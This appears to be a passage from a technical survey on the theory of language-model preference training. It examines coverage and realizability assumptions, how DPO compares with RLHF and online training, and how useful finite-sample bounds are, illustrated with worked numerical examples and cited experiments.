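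The main theorem shows that next-token prediction can achieve a good coverage profile even when the KL bound is vacuous. In experiments on finding paths through graphs, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the response, but the coverage profile did not. With continued training, the KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the source of the text, and the link to later training also requires good responses to appear in the text reasonably often.

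Fine-tuning can reduce this coverage by fitting common responses more and more closely. Malladi and colleagues skip the training examples on which the model has already improved most. On MBPP+, this raised pass@16 from 74.7% to 78.8% but lowered first-attempt accuracy from 53.0% to 51.4%. It did not change pass@16 on one of the mathematics benchmarks. Across their tests, starting reinforcement learning from checkpoints trained this way improved final first-attempt accuracy by up to 3.9 points.

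Reinforcement learning can fail completely without initial coverage. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded models only for producing a particular quotation. Models that had practically no initial chance of producing it, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B, never learned to. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method rewarded only for final outcomes needs exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the base model.

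A model that starts with good coverage may lose it during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO. They construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least about one time in six. During training, the average reward rises steadily while the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty.

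A simpler case shows how the decline can begin. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, a common response has a reward of 0.95 and a probability of 2/3, and a bad response has a reward of 0 and a probability of 1/6. The first update makes the common response more likely and both the bad and the best responses less likely. Coverage measured on the base model is therefore a poor guide to coverage halfway through training. Huang and colleagues prove that, for policies with fixed features, periodically resetting the reference policy to the latest model prevents the collapse.

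### When the prompts change

All these coefficients compare responses on prompts drawn from one distribution $\rho$. Chen and colleagues assume that pretraining and later training share the same prompts, and note that relaxing this assumption requires an additional coefficient for the mismatch. Measurements during training cannot determine that coefficient, because it depends on what users will ask later. A plot of prompt embeddings like RPO's cannot determine it either.

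After deployment, a developer can compare logged prompts with the training prompts. Separating new kinds of prompts from familiar ones is more informative than reporting the largest ratio of deployment frequency to training frequency, which a single new topic makes infinite. Suppose 98% of deployed prompts are of kinds at most three times as common in deployment as in training, and 2% are new. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the comparison policy gives the best response to every prompt, a training gap of 0.05 implies a deployment gap of at most $3\times0.05+0.02=0.17$.

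In chat, each prompt includes the conversation so far, so a new policy's earlier answers change its later prompts. The distribution of prompts therefore changes even when the same users ask the same questions.

### Conditions that a developer can verify

Developers can avoid this problem by comparing models instead of measuring each one's coverage directly. Chen and colleagues describe a tournament between checkpoints. For each pair, the developer counts the held-out texts to which one checkpoint gives at least $N$ times the probability that the other does. The developer then picks the checkpoint whose highest count against it, from any single rival, is lowest. This calculation doesn't use the probabilities under the unknown source $\pi_D$. The theorem guarantees that the chosen checkpoint's coverage is nearly as good as the best candidate's, with some loss in the factor $N$, but the best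 candidate's coverage may itself be poor.

In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) replace a worst-case assumption with one they call "empirically verifiable". Their method builds a response in steps and accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on its predicted reward and a learned baseline. The first version of the theorem requires that, from every partial response, the predicted reward exceeds the baseline no more than a fixed share of the time, such as half. The weaker version requires this only with high probability. A developer can sample steps and count how often the predicted reward exceeds the baseline, since both numbers are available.

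In that theorem, "coverage" refers to a limit on how often predictions exceed a baseline, not a limit on the ratio between two policies. The guarantee is also narrower, since it is only that the samples come close to the distribution defined by the predicted rewards. The condition is easier to verify largely because the guarantee doesn't involve the true reward.

How well researchers can test coverage depends on which version they mean. They can test feature coverage for a known policy and fixed features. They can partly test the ratio between two available models, because samples can reveal poor coverage but cannot rule it out. They cannot test coverage of the best chat policy, because identifying that policy requires the true reward. On programming or mathematics tasks with a reliable checker, they can use pass@k to partly test single-policy coverage, at least for the prompts in the test.

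## Testing realizability and the function class

Good coverage helps little if the function class doesn't contain the true function. Realizability becomes more plausible as the class grows, but the bound grows too, as the earlier calculation for RPO showed. A useful bound therefore requires a small class.

### Evidence against realizability

No test on held-out data can confirm realizability. If the best function in a class is wrong on only one prompt in 100,000, a test with 10,000 comparisons will contain no such prompt about 90% of the time. A test can refute the assumption, though, for example by showing that a reward model's error exceeds the noise between raters.

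To measure that noise, a developer can collect two independent votes on each held-out pair. If a share $p$ of raters prefers the first response, two raters disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. The best possible prediction is $p$, and its mean squared error against a single vote is $p(1-p)$, half the disagreement rate. If raters disagree on 25% of pairs, a perfect reward model would have a mean squared error of 0.125. If the actual model's error is 0.17, the remaining 0.045 means that its predicted vote shares have a root-mean-square error of about 21 percentage points.

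Accuracy is harder to interpret. With the same 25% disagreement, the best possible accuracy is 85% if every pair splits 85–15, but only 75% if raters are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A reward model that scores 75% could therefore be at the maximum or ten points below it. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a published accuracy, such as the 70% that Li, Qian and colleagues reached on UltraFeedback, doesn't show how close the model is to the maximum.

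Excess error can also come from too little data. If the class contains the truth and has a fixed number of weights, the excess squared error falls roughly by half each time the data double. If it instead goes from 0.030 to 0.025 to 0.0225 over two doublings, it is approaching a floor of 0.02. That floor is evidence that the class doesn't contain the truth, unless training fails to find the best function in the class.

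Another test is to compare a class with a larger one that includes it. If the small class contains the truth and data are plentiful, the larger one cannot do better. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reports such experiments, which trained only the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a model's layers. Accuracy generally rose as more layers were trained, with smaller gains beyond 75%. This suggests that the smaller classes lacked the best policy, but the levelling off doesn't show that the full network contains it. Zhang and colleagues' larger Bradley–Terry reward model scored higher on RewardBench than their smaller one, but this is weaker evidence against the smaller model's class, because the two base models also differ in their pretraining.

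A reward model can have a systematic bias, such as one towards long answers, even when its overall error looks acceptable. Suppose it predicts that the longer answer will win 65% of held-out comparisons, but raters choose it in 58% of 10,000 votes. The standard error is about half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain the difference. If more data and longer training don't remove it, the function class is the likely cause. This check finds only bias that the model adds to the raters' own. If raters favour length, a model can match their votes exactly and still reward padding.

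### What DPO estimates when the class is too small

Every policy corresponds to an implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a limited class of policies can express only a limited set of rewards, $\mathcal R_\Pi$. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator* shows that with votes in exact Bradley–Terry proportions, DPO chooses

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R_\Pi}\ \sum_{(y,y')} n_{y,y'}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p^\star_{y,y'}\,\|\,p^{\,r}_{y,y'}\big),$$

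where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons of a pair, $p^\star$ is the true vote share and $p^{\,r}$ is the share that $r$ predicts. If some reward in the set fits every pair, each term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce them on others, and the counts decide which.

The paper gives an example with three responses and a policy that has a single trainable weight $\theta$. Let the true rewards of A, B and C be 1, 2 and 0. The policy gives them probabilities in the proportions $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so training can only trade A against B. The reference policy has $\theta=0$ and gives each response a third. With $\beta=1$ and unlimited votes, the results for different mixtures of pairs are:

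| Comparisons in the dataset | $\theta$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| A third of each pair | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| 80% A–B, 10% each of the others | −0.49 | 19%, 50%, 31% | 1.19 |
| 80% B–C, 10% each of the others | −1.21 | 6%, 72%, 21% | 1.51 |
| 80% A–C, 10% each of the others | +0.31 | 44%, 24%, 32% | 0.91 |

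When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO makes B, the best response, less likely and leaves the model worse than before training. Raters prefer A to C 73% of the time, and the policy can fit this preference only by raising $\theta$, which lowers the probability of B. The model gets worse whenever the A–C comparisons outnumber twice the A–B comparisons plus 1.65 times the B–C comparisons. Poor coverage is not the cause, since no policy can raise any response's probability by more than a factor of three.

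Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem here if its reward model has a separate score for each response. The reward model then learns the rewards 1, 2 and 0 from any of the mixtures, and the second stage picks the best $\theta$ under the KL penalty. That $\theta$ is about −1.0 and gives an average reward of 1.42. With an accurate reward model and exact optimization, the average reward cannot fall below the reference policy's, because keeping the reference policy is always an option and incurs no penalty. This advantage depends on the reward class containing the true reward when the policy class does not contain the optimal policy.

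The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to each response's implied reward. The corrections must not change the first small step that RLHF would take from the reference policy, so in the example A and B must get the same correction. AuxDPO can fit the votes exactly with $\theta=-0.5$ and a correction of 1.5 for both, whatever the mixture of pairs.

The accompanying theorem guarantees agreement with RLHF only when $\beta$ is large enough, and how large depends on how sharply the network's probabilities curve as its weights change. In the example, RLHF's best value of $\beta\theta$ approaches −0.5 as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta=1$ it is −1.0, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far as RLHF.

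The restriction on the corrections is also a problem for large networks, because satisfying it exactly normally means setting every correction to zero, which is ordinary DPO. The restriction amounts to one equation for every trainable weight, so an eight-billion-weight model has far more equations than the 120,000 corrections that come from 60,000 comparisons. The implementation for large models therefore uses a penalty within each batch of data and deliberately keeps the corrections away from zero. Because it has far more weights than training responses, such a network can probably fit almost any scores on those responses, at least for small changes to its weights. The failure in the example is more plausible when developers train only a few weights.

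AuxDPO did better than DPO in the experiments. After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when only the last layer or a small set of added weights was trained, as the theory would suggest. But the experiments did not vary how often each pair appeared, so they don't show that the mixture of pairs caused DPO's weaker results. Training the same model on reweighted versions of one dataset would test this directly.

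### More data and the wrong answer

In the mixture with 80% A–C comparisons, collecting more votes makes DPO less likely to improve the policy. With 10 comparisons, DPO raises the probability of B, the best response, about 26% of the time, because of chance variation in the votes. With 100 comparisons this happens about 2% of the time, and with 1,000 less than once in a billion.

A confidence interval for $\theta$ doesn't show how far DPO's estimate is from the best value, −1.0. The 95% interval is about $0.31\pm3.1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.28 to 0.34 with 10,000 comparisons and ten times narrower with a million. The best value lies far outside both. The interval correctly describes the uncertainty about the value DPO converges to, but a developer who reads it as uncertainty about the best policy will become more confident in a wrong answer with more data.

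Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, prove a general version of this for a different problem, the reliability of several AI agents working together. They consider a lower bound equal to a fitted statistical model's estimate minus a safety margin proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. If the model overestimates reliability by a fixed amount, the probability that the bound is valid tends to zero as data accumulate.

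In one example, each of three agents succeeds 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. Under a standard model of dependence, all three succeed together 39.2% of the time. Under another distribution with the same individual and pairwise rates, they do so 33.0% of the time. No amount of data on individuals and pairs can distinguish the two. If the safety margin subtracted from the model's estimate is less than 6.2 percentage points, the resulting lower bound is too high when the second distribution is the true one.

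Bhardwaj and colleagues instead use the lowest reliability that any distribution could have, given the measurements. This resembles pessimism in RLHF, except that their minimum is taken over every possible distribution, which always includes the true one. RPO minimizes only over the reward functions in its class, so it gives no protection if the true reward is not among them.

### Features, reward limits and unfinished training

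The table grades the main conditions on the class by what a developer could check.

| Condition | Possible check | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The class contains the truth | Compare the error with rater noise, more data and larger classes | Partly testable |
| Features stay fixed | Freeze them, or compare them before and after training | Testable |
| The class is convex | Proof for linear rewards; for networks, a search for two functions whose average the network cannot fit | Testable for linear rewards, partly testable for networks |
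| The learned reward is bounded | Clip the scores | Testable |
| The true reward is bounded | Look for votes too lopsided for the proposed limit | Partly testable |
| Training finds an exact optimum | For linear rewards, check that the slope of the loss is zero; for networks, look for a run with lower loss | Testable for linear rewards, partly testable for networks |

Convexity matters because RPO's equivalence proof depends on it, and the counterexample from Huang and colleagues uses a non-convex class. A developer can often satisfy one of the other conditions only by making another less plausible.

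For example, a developer can freeze all but the last layer of a reward model so that the learned reward is linear in fixed features. The linear theorem then requires the true reward to be linear in those features too, which pretraining did not optimize for this purpose. Training the whole network relaxes that requirement, but it also changes the features, so the theorem no longer applies.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume fixed features and a linear true reward, and treat that reward as known during training. They also assume that no prompt has more possible responses than there are features. With 4,096 features, a prompt could have at most 4,096 responses, a tiny fraction of the possible 100-token answers. Their simulations use 24 and 32 features. They warn in the impact statement that applying the guarantees in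 safety-critical settings without allowing for misspecification could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

Votes can be evidence that an assumed limit on the true reward is too low. If $R_{\max}=5$, as in the earlier example, the probability of 1,000 unanimous votes is at most about 0.1%, so observing them would be strong evidence against that limit. But no set of votes can show that a limit is high enough for responses that nobody has compared.

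Some theorems limit the policy instead. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) assumes that the two responses' log-ratios to a base policy never differ by more than a fixed amount. In the Hugging Face run described earlier, the average difference was 20.5 (the learned reward difference divided by $\beta$), so the limit must be at least that large. At this difference, the DPO loss curve is about 16 times flatter than at zero. This weakens the guarantee, because policies with very different probabilities can have nearly the same loss.

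Exact optimization is a demanding condition for a network. Many weight settings can fit the same comparisons but score new responses differently, and training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum. Agarwal and colleagues model early stopping by restricting the policy class to policies within a certain distance of the starting weights. This brings the theory closer to practice, but realizability must hold for the smaller class. They also compare the result with a weaker target than the best policy online RLHF could reach.

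Some other theorems give bounds that also depend on the number of training steps. Li, Yi and colleagues bound the gap by a term of order $n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ prompts plus one of order $T^{-1/4}$ for $T$ steps, each of which uses all the data. If each step uses one random prompt instead, the second term becomes $T^{-1/8}$. Making the two terms equal, ignoring constants, takes $n^2$ steps with all the data or $n^4$ steps with one prompt at a time. For 60,000 prompts, that is 3.6 billion steps with all the data or about $10^{19}$ with one prompt at a time. The bound also applies to the step at which the slope of the objective is smallest, whereas developers normally keep the model from the last step.

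*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) proves faster convergence for linear rewards. In its bound, the squared distance from the best-fitting reward shrinks by a factor of $1-1/n$ with each pass through the data. For $n = 60{,}000$ comparisons, the bound guarantees a reduction to 1% of the starting value only after about 276,000 passes, while the RPO experiments used one or two. Real training may converge much sooner, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a run of ordinary length will get close to the best-fitting reward.

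### Bounds with an explicit error term

The theorems for χPO and RPO assume realizability, so they guarantee nothing if the truth lies even slightly outside the class. Other theorems add a term that grows with the mismatch. Nika and colleagues assume that some linear reward is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward for every response. Their bound for RLHF then includes an extra $2\epsilon$, which more data cannot remove. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon=0.05$, the bound never falls below 0.1.

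This term can be too small, because fitting a reward can magnify the mismatch. Suppose responses D, E and F have true rewards of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.20. A linear function with the values 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20 is within 0.05 of all three. But if raters compare only D with E, the fitted function will rise by 0.05 from D to E. If F lies in the same direction from D as E does, but five times as far, the fitted value of F is 0.25 above that of D, and the policy picks F. The true reward of F is 0.25 below that of E, although $2\epsilon$ is only 0.1. When nearly all prompts are like this one, the average gap also exceeds the stated limit. The theorem multiplies its sampling error, but not the mismatch, by a measure of coverage.

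For DPO, Nika and colleagues give a different extra term that shrinks with $\beta$, and they conclude that DPO handles an unrealizable reward better than RLHF does. But their theorem assumes that the policy class contains the best penalized policy. When the reference policy belongs to the same class, the exact solution implies that the true reward is linear in the policy's features, apart from a shift for each prompt. They are therefore comparing DPO with the right features to RLHF with the wrong ones. The example with A, B and C shows how DPO can fail without the right features.

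*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) presents both a result that fails abruptly and one with an error term. It studies ranking error, the share of comparisons in which the model disagrees with the rater. Its negative theorem covers function classes in which some pair of responses, such as two near-synonyms, always gets nearly equal scores. For such a class, a DPO loss close to the lowest achievable guarantees nothing about ranking error.

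For instance, suppose that no function in the class can separate two responses by more than 0.01. With $\beta=1$, the lowest possible loss on that pair is 0.688. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher, but can rank them wrongly. If the data contain only this pair, the ranking error is then 100%. The practical harm may be slight, since confusing two near-synonyms seldom matters. Ranking error gives that mistake the same weight as confusing a safe answer with a dangerous one.

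The theorem concerns a loss close to the best in the class, which may be far from zero. The paper's abstract goes further and states that ranking error can stay high even when the loss reaches zero. This is false for DPO, because a wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. An average loss of 0.01 therefore means that at most 1.4% of pairs are wrong.

The positive result changes the loss so that the preferred response must win by a margin $\gamma$. When one function in the class does best on every pair at once, the bound becomes

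$$\text{ranking error}-\text{lowest possible ranking error}\ \le\ \frac{\text{excess training loss}}{\log(1+e^{\gamma})}+A_\gamma.$$

The error term $A_\gamma$ measures how much harder it is to meet the margin than to rank correctly. If raters are unanimous and scores can differ by at most 2, $A_\gamma$ is 0.24 for a margin of 1 and 0.53 for a margin of 4. A larger margin reduces the effect of excess training loss but increases $A_\gamma$.

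Rater noise also contributes to $A_\gamma$. If raters split 70–30 on every pair, the term is 0.54 for a margin of 1, even when the class contains the true reward. Adding this to the lowest possible ranking error, 30%, gives a bound of 84%, which is worse than the 50% error rate of coin flips. An explicit error term keeps the theorem valid under misspecification, but the bound can still be vacuous.

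Mohri and Zhong also propose SA-DPO, which sets a smaller margin for responses with similar meanings. They measured how often Qwen2.5-7B met a target margin on test pairs. The rate was 58.0% after DPO, 63.0% after SimPO (which uses a fixed margin), and 72.3% after SA-DPO. They attribute the misses to the model's limited capacity, but noisy labels or unfinished training could also have caused them.

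A developer with a finished model can find its ranking error without any of these bounds by counting the wrongly ranked pairs in held-out data. This requires no assumption about the function class, but the result applies only to responses like those in that data.

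## Experiments that test what the theory predicts

Researchers can also test a theorem by training models and comparing the results with its conclusion, but most of the bounds above are too large to test this way. Any result would satisfy RPO's bound of 17, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If repeated training runs exceeded a smaller bound, at least one assumption must be false, though the theorem would still be true. Good results would not confirm the assumptions, because a method can work well for reasons unrelated to its proof.

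Benchmarks also don't measure the true reward, which nobody knows for real users. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), whose method is a different one also called RPO, avoids this problem with a synthetic experiment, where the judge behind the preference data is available to score the trained models.

Experiments reveal more when a theorem predicts that two methods will do equally well, or when bounds predict which tasks will take longest to learn.

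### Comparisons with equally tuned methods

The independent comparisons below show how much the choice of method matters, and whether methods derived from the RLHF objective do better than others. They don't include χPO or Liu and colleagues' RPO, so they can't show whether methods with finite-sample guarantees do better.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods that, like DPO, learn from a fixed set of comparisons. They tuned all eight over the same grid, with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. The table shows Arena-Hard scores for Llama 3.1 8B after training on UltraFeedback, and how often GPT-4o preferred summaries of Reddit posts by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to reference summaries. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores,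 while a pointwise loss separately pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down.

| Method | Loss | Arena-Hard, 8B | Summaries, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% | 91.6% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% | 90.2% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% | 91.4% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% | 91.2% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% | 92.6% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% | 91.4% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% | 91.8% |
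| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% | 87.2% |

The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of up to 2 points, and the model scored 2.6% before preference training, so most of the improvement is common to all the methods. Deriving a method from the RLHF objective gave it no visible advantage. DPO is derived from that objective, but ORPO, which scores a response by its odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$, is not, and SimPO drops the reference policy.

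All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on Arena-Hard. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 70. The same thing happened with Mistral 7B, but results for the 3B model were mixed, and a pointwise method came first on summaries.

This pattern fits the theory, in which comparisons reveal only differences in reward. They therefore can't determine each response's absolute score, which some losses also try to set. Gorbatovski and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that pointwise training uses some of the network's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt together. They expect this to matter mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

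In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on school mathematics with 20 preference methods, using five random seeds for each. DPO solved 49.8% of the GSM8K test problems on average. After correcting for 19 comparisons, Li found that none of the other methods was significantly better than DPO, and that SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. A variant called RobustDPO scored 1.1 points higher than DPO, a difference well within the noise.

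These results don't show that the methods are equally good. DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, so a method with the same variation would have had to beat DPO by about 6 points to pass the test. The best variant, ORPO, beat it by 4.1 points and so did not pass. Li also used each method's published default settings instead of tuning them. For 12 of the 20 methods, a fault in how the software ordered the data made the final training loss identical for every seed, so those runs may not have been independent repeats.

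The ranking also changed with model size. In a separate comparison, SimPO was the worst of five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7%, and the best at 7 billion, with 85.8%, where DPO scored 83.9%. None of the bounds above would predict this reversal. Li attributes part of it to formatting, because the strict grader rejects correct answers in the wrong format. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) had compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, but at a single model size, so it could not have detected such a reversal.

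Results for ORPO are relevant to RPO because ORPO's original loss, like RPO's, adds an imitation term to a preference term. That version had the highest average among Li's 20 methods. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model, ORPO had a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 24.1% without the imitation term and 13.4% with it. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that ORPO cut the MT-Bench score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 6.3 to 2.1, while five other methods left it between 6.2 and 6.6. They report no margins of error, but a drop this large is unlikely to be noise.

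None of this contradicts the theorem about RPO. ORPO gives imitation at least as much weight as preference, whereas RPO's experiments probably gave it far less. The results suggest the benefit of an imitation term depends heavily on its weight and the training setup.

Sinha and colleagues also provide evidence about whether features stay fixed during preference training, as some theorems assume. At each layer of a model, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish preferred from rejected responses using the model's activations. For the Llama and Qwen models, new classifiers trained after DPO and ORPO did worse. They would have done equally well if the activations had stayed the same, so the features had changed, even though the team trained only a small set of added weights. Theorems that assume fixed features therefore don't describe these runs.

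### Why online training beats DPO

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and online RLHF have the same solutions under three idealized conditions: the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, the policy class contains the best solutions, and training finds an exact optimum.

The exact solution for the KL-penalized policy shows why. If the best-fitting reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, training on it multiplies the reference policy by $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The result is $\pi$, the policy that DPO would have found directly. Sampling new responses doesn't add information about people's preferences either, because the reward model that labels them was trained on the same votes.

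The equivalence holds even when coverage is poor. This does not contradict Song and colleagues' proof that DPO needs broader coverage than online RLHF, because their proof requires a bounded learned reward, and a reward model that can express every log-ratio has no such bound.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. Their online method uses the same loss and settings as DPO. It samples 25 summaries per post, ranks them with a reward model trained on the original votes, and trains on the best and worst. The table, from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones, averaged over three seeds.

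| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | — |
| Online DPO after fine-tuning | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training won by about 6 points with the same number of training steps, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. To find out which, the team tested several explanations. If extra samples gave online training its advantage by making the optimum easier to find, adding more should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. Another possible explanation was that the reward model had been trained on more varied responses, but online training after DPO still improved the result when all the data came from one model.

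Poor coverage is a better-supported explanation, but Swamy and colleagues argue that it is incomplete. HyPO, from Song and colleagues, adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO's objective, but this doesn't completely close the gap with online training. Online training also performed better in these experiments even though both methods used the same form of penalty.

An ordinary reward model gives a whole response one score, while DPO's implied reward is a sum over tokens. In the most direct test, the team trained both kinds of model from the same starting network on the same votes, and the ordinary reward model predicted held-out votes better. The two kinds therefore learn different reward functions in practice, even if the sets of functions they can represent are nearly identical in theory.

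Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. On their account, online training first finds a simple reward and then a policy optimal for it, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. The theorem would still be true, because when the data leave many solutions equally good, it implies only that both methods have the same set of solutions. Training may lead the two methods to different solutions in that set.

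Three results fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size as the policy. With two-word summaries, for which writing should be about as easy as judging, online training raised DPO's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The third test scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human summary that the model never sees. A simple judge cannot predict this score, and online training did not improve it (0.352, compared with 0.354 for DPO).

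The last two results have other possible explanations. Coverage is much better for two-word summaries because probability ratios multiply with every token, so a theory based on coverage would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help, whether or not judging is easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

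The online advantage varies with the task. In Li's comparison, an online method solved 58.0% of the GSM8K problems and DPO solved 49.1%. On the harder problems in MATH, the same trained models solved 26.6% and 26.5%, respectively.

### Why greedy methods learn the best response quickly

Wu and colleagues proved that the total regret of greedy methods, which use their current estimates unaltered, grows like $\log T$. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that this rate looks pessimistic compared with the methods' practical success because this measure of regret sets a stricter standard than many uses require. It falls to zero only when the policy gives every response exactly the right probability, whereas Kang considers only whether the learned reward ranks the best response first.

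In the example of the two presidents, with $\beta=1$ and a true reward difference of 1, the best penalized policy names Ramaphosa 64% of the time. A learner that estimates the difference as 0.8 names him 60% of the time, so it has some regret by the stricter measure. But it ranks him first, so its regret by Kang's measure is zero.

With a fixed dataset of $n$ comparisons, Kang bounds the expected loss from choosing the top-ranked response by

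$$2\,\Delta_{\max}\,\mathcal N\,e^{-cn},\qquad c=\frac{\gamma^2}{128\,(\log 2+2B)^2},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class and $B$ limits the rewards. For online greedy training, the total loss stays below a constant however long training lasts.

The proof assumes realizability and a fixed minimum gap between the best response and all others under every reward function in the class. A reward function that picks a wrong response must then differ noticeably from the true one, so on average it fits the votes worse by at least some $\gamma>0$. The probability that it by chance fits the observed votes at least as well as the true one falls exponentially with the number of votes.

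The constants are again large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.01$, the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 34 million comparisons, even before counting the size of the class. Poor coverage shrinks $\gamma$ and so raises this number. If a wrong reward function differs from the true one only on an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts, about two comparisons in a million can reveal the difference. Reaching 0.1 then takes more than 100 trillion comparisons.

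The minimum gap is also hard to satisfy for text, because adding a comma to the best answer hardly changes its value. Kang interprets the condition as a gap between responses that users can tell apart. But the class must exclude every reward function that scores another response almost as high as the best one, while Mohri and Zhong's negative theorem applies to classes in which near-synonyms always get nearly equal scores.

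Kang's simulation used Wu and colleagues' setup with six responses and no language model. The loss from picking the top-ranked response fell close to zero well before 100 rounds of online training. With fixed data, an exponential curve fitted the decline in loss better than one proportional to $1/n$, explaining 88% of the variation versus 66%. Kang chose this problem for its sufficiently large gap after rejecting 46 others, and acknowledges that the fitted reward class as a whole does not meet the gap condition. The simulation supports the distinction between ranking the best response first and learning every probability, but not the claim that this distinction explains why greedy methods succeed in language models.

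### Bounds as predictors of learning time

A bound that is far too large can still be useful if it is larger for harder problems. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan tested this in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. They used a program to list every reachable state, in some cases tens of millions, in each of 155 small environments from Atari games, other video games and grid puzzles. This let them calculate several theoretical bounds exactly and compare them with the number of steps PPO needed to find the best policy.

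PPO succeeded within five million steps in 95 environments. For those environments, the table gives each bound's rank correlation with PPO's actual learning time (1 would mean a perfect ranking) and the typical factor by which the bound and the actual time differed.

| Basis of the bound | Rank correlation | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case: trying every sequence of moves | 0.24 | 72 billion |
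| Time for random play to reach every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million |
| Number of moves ahead that affect the best choice | 0.69 | 110,000 |
| Number of states, for a learner that explores systematically | 0.26 | 20 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 |

A bound can be far off in size and still be a useful predictor. The bound based on moves ahead was off by a factor of about 100,000 but ranked the environments fairly well, while the one based on the number of states was the closest in size but ranked them poorly. This partly supports the theorists' reply that the form of a bound can be informative even when its constants are not, but only a comparison with real learning times can show which bounds these are.

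The effective horizon comes from a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of the next few moves, plays each one out several times with random moves, and picks the move with the best average result. With $A$ possible moves and games of $T$ steps, the algorithm needs $T^2A^H$ steps, where $H$ is the effective horizon. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three possible moves, $H$ is at most 10.2, so the bound is about 180 million steps. The worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$ steps, and PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

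Laidlaw and colleagues arrived at this measure after noticing that in 104 of the environments, the best move is the one with the highest average score when all later moves are random. PPO solved 77% of these environments and 29% of the rest. Because the idea came from the same environments they tested it on, the correlation of 0.81 may be somewhat inflated. They also tested the measure on new versions of the puzzles with altered rewards. Three of the other four bounds do not depend on rewards, so they could not predict any effect of the change.

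The study covers only environments without randomness, and the effective horizon does not account for a learner's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states. Language models depend on this ability, and they have too many possible responses to list.

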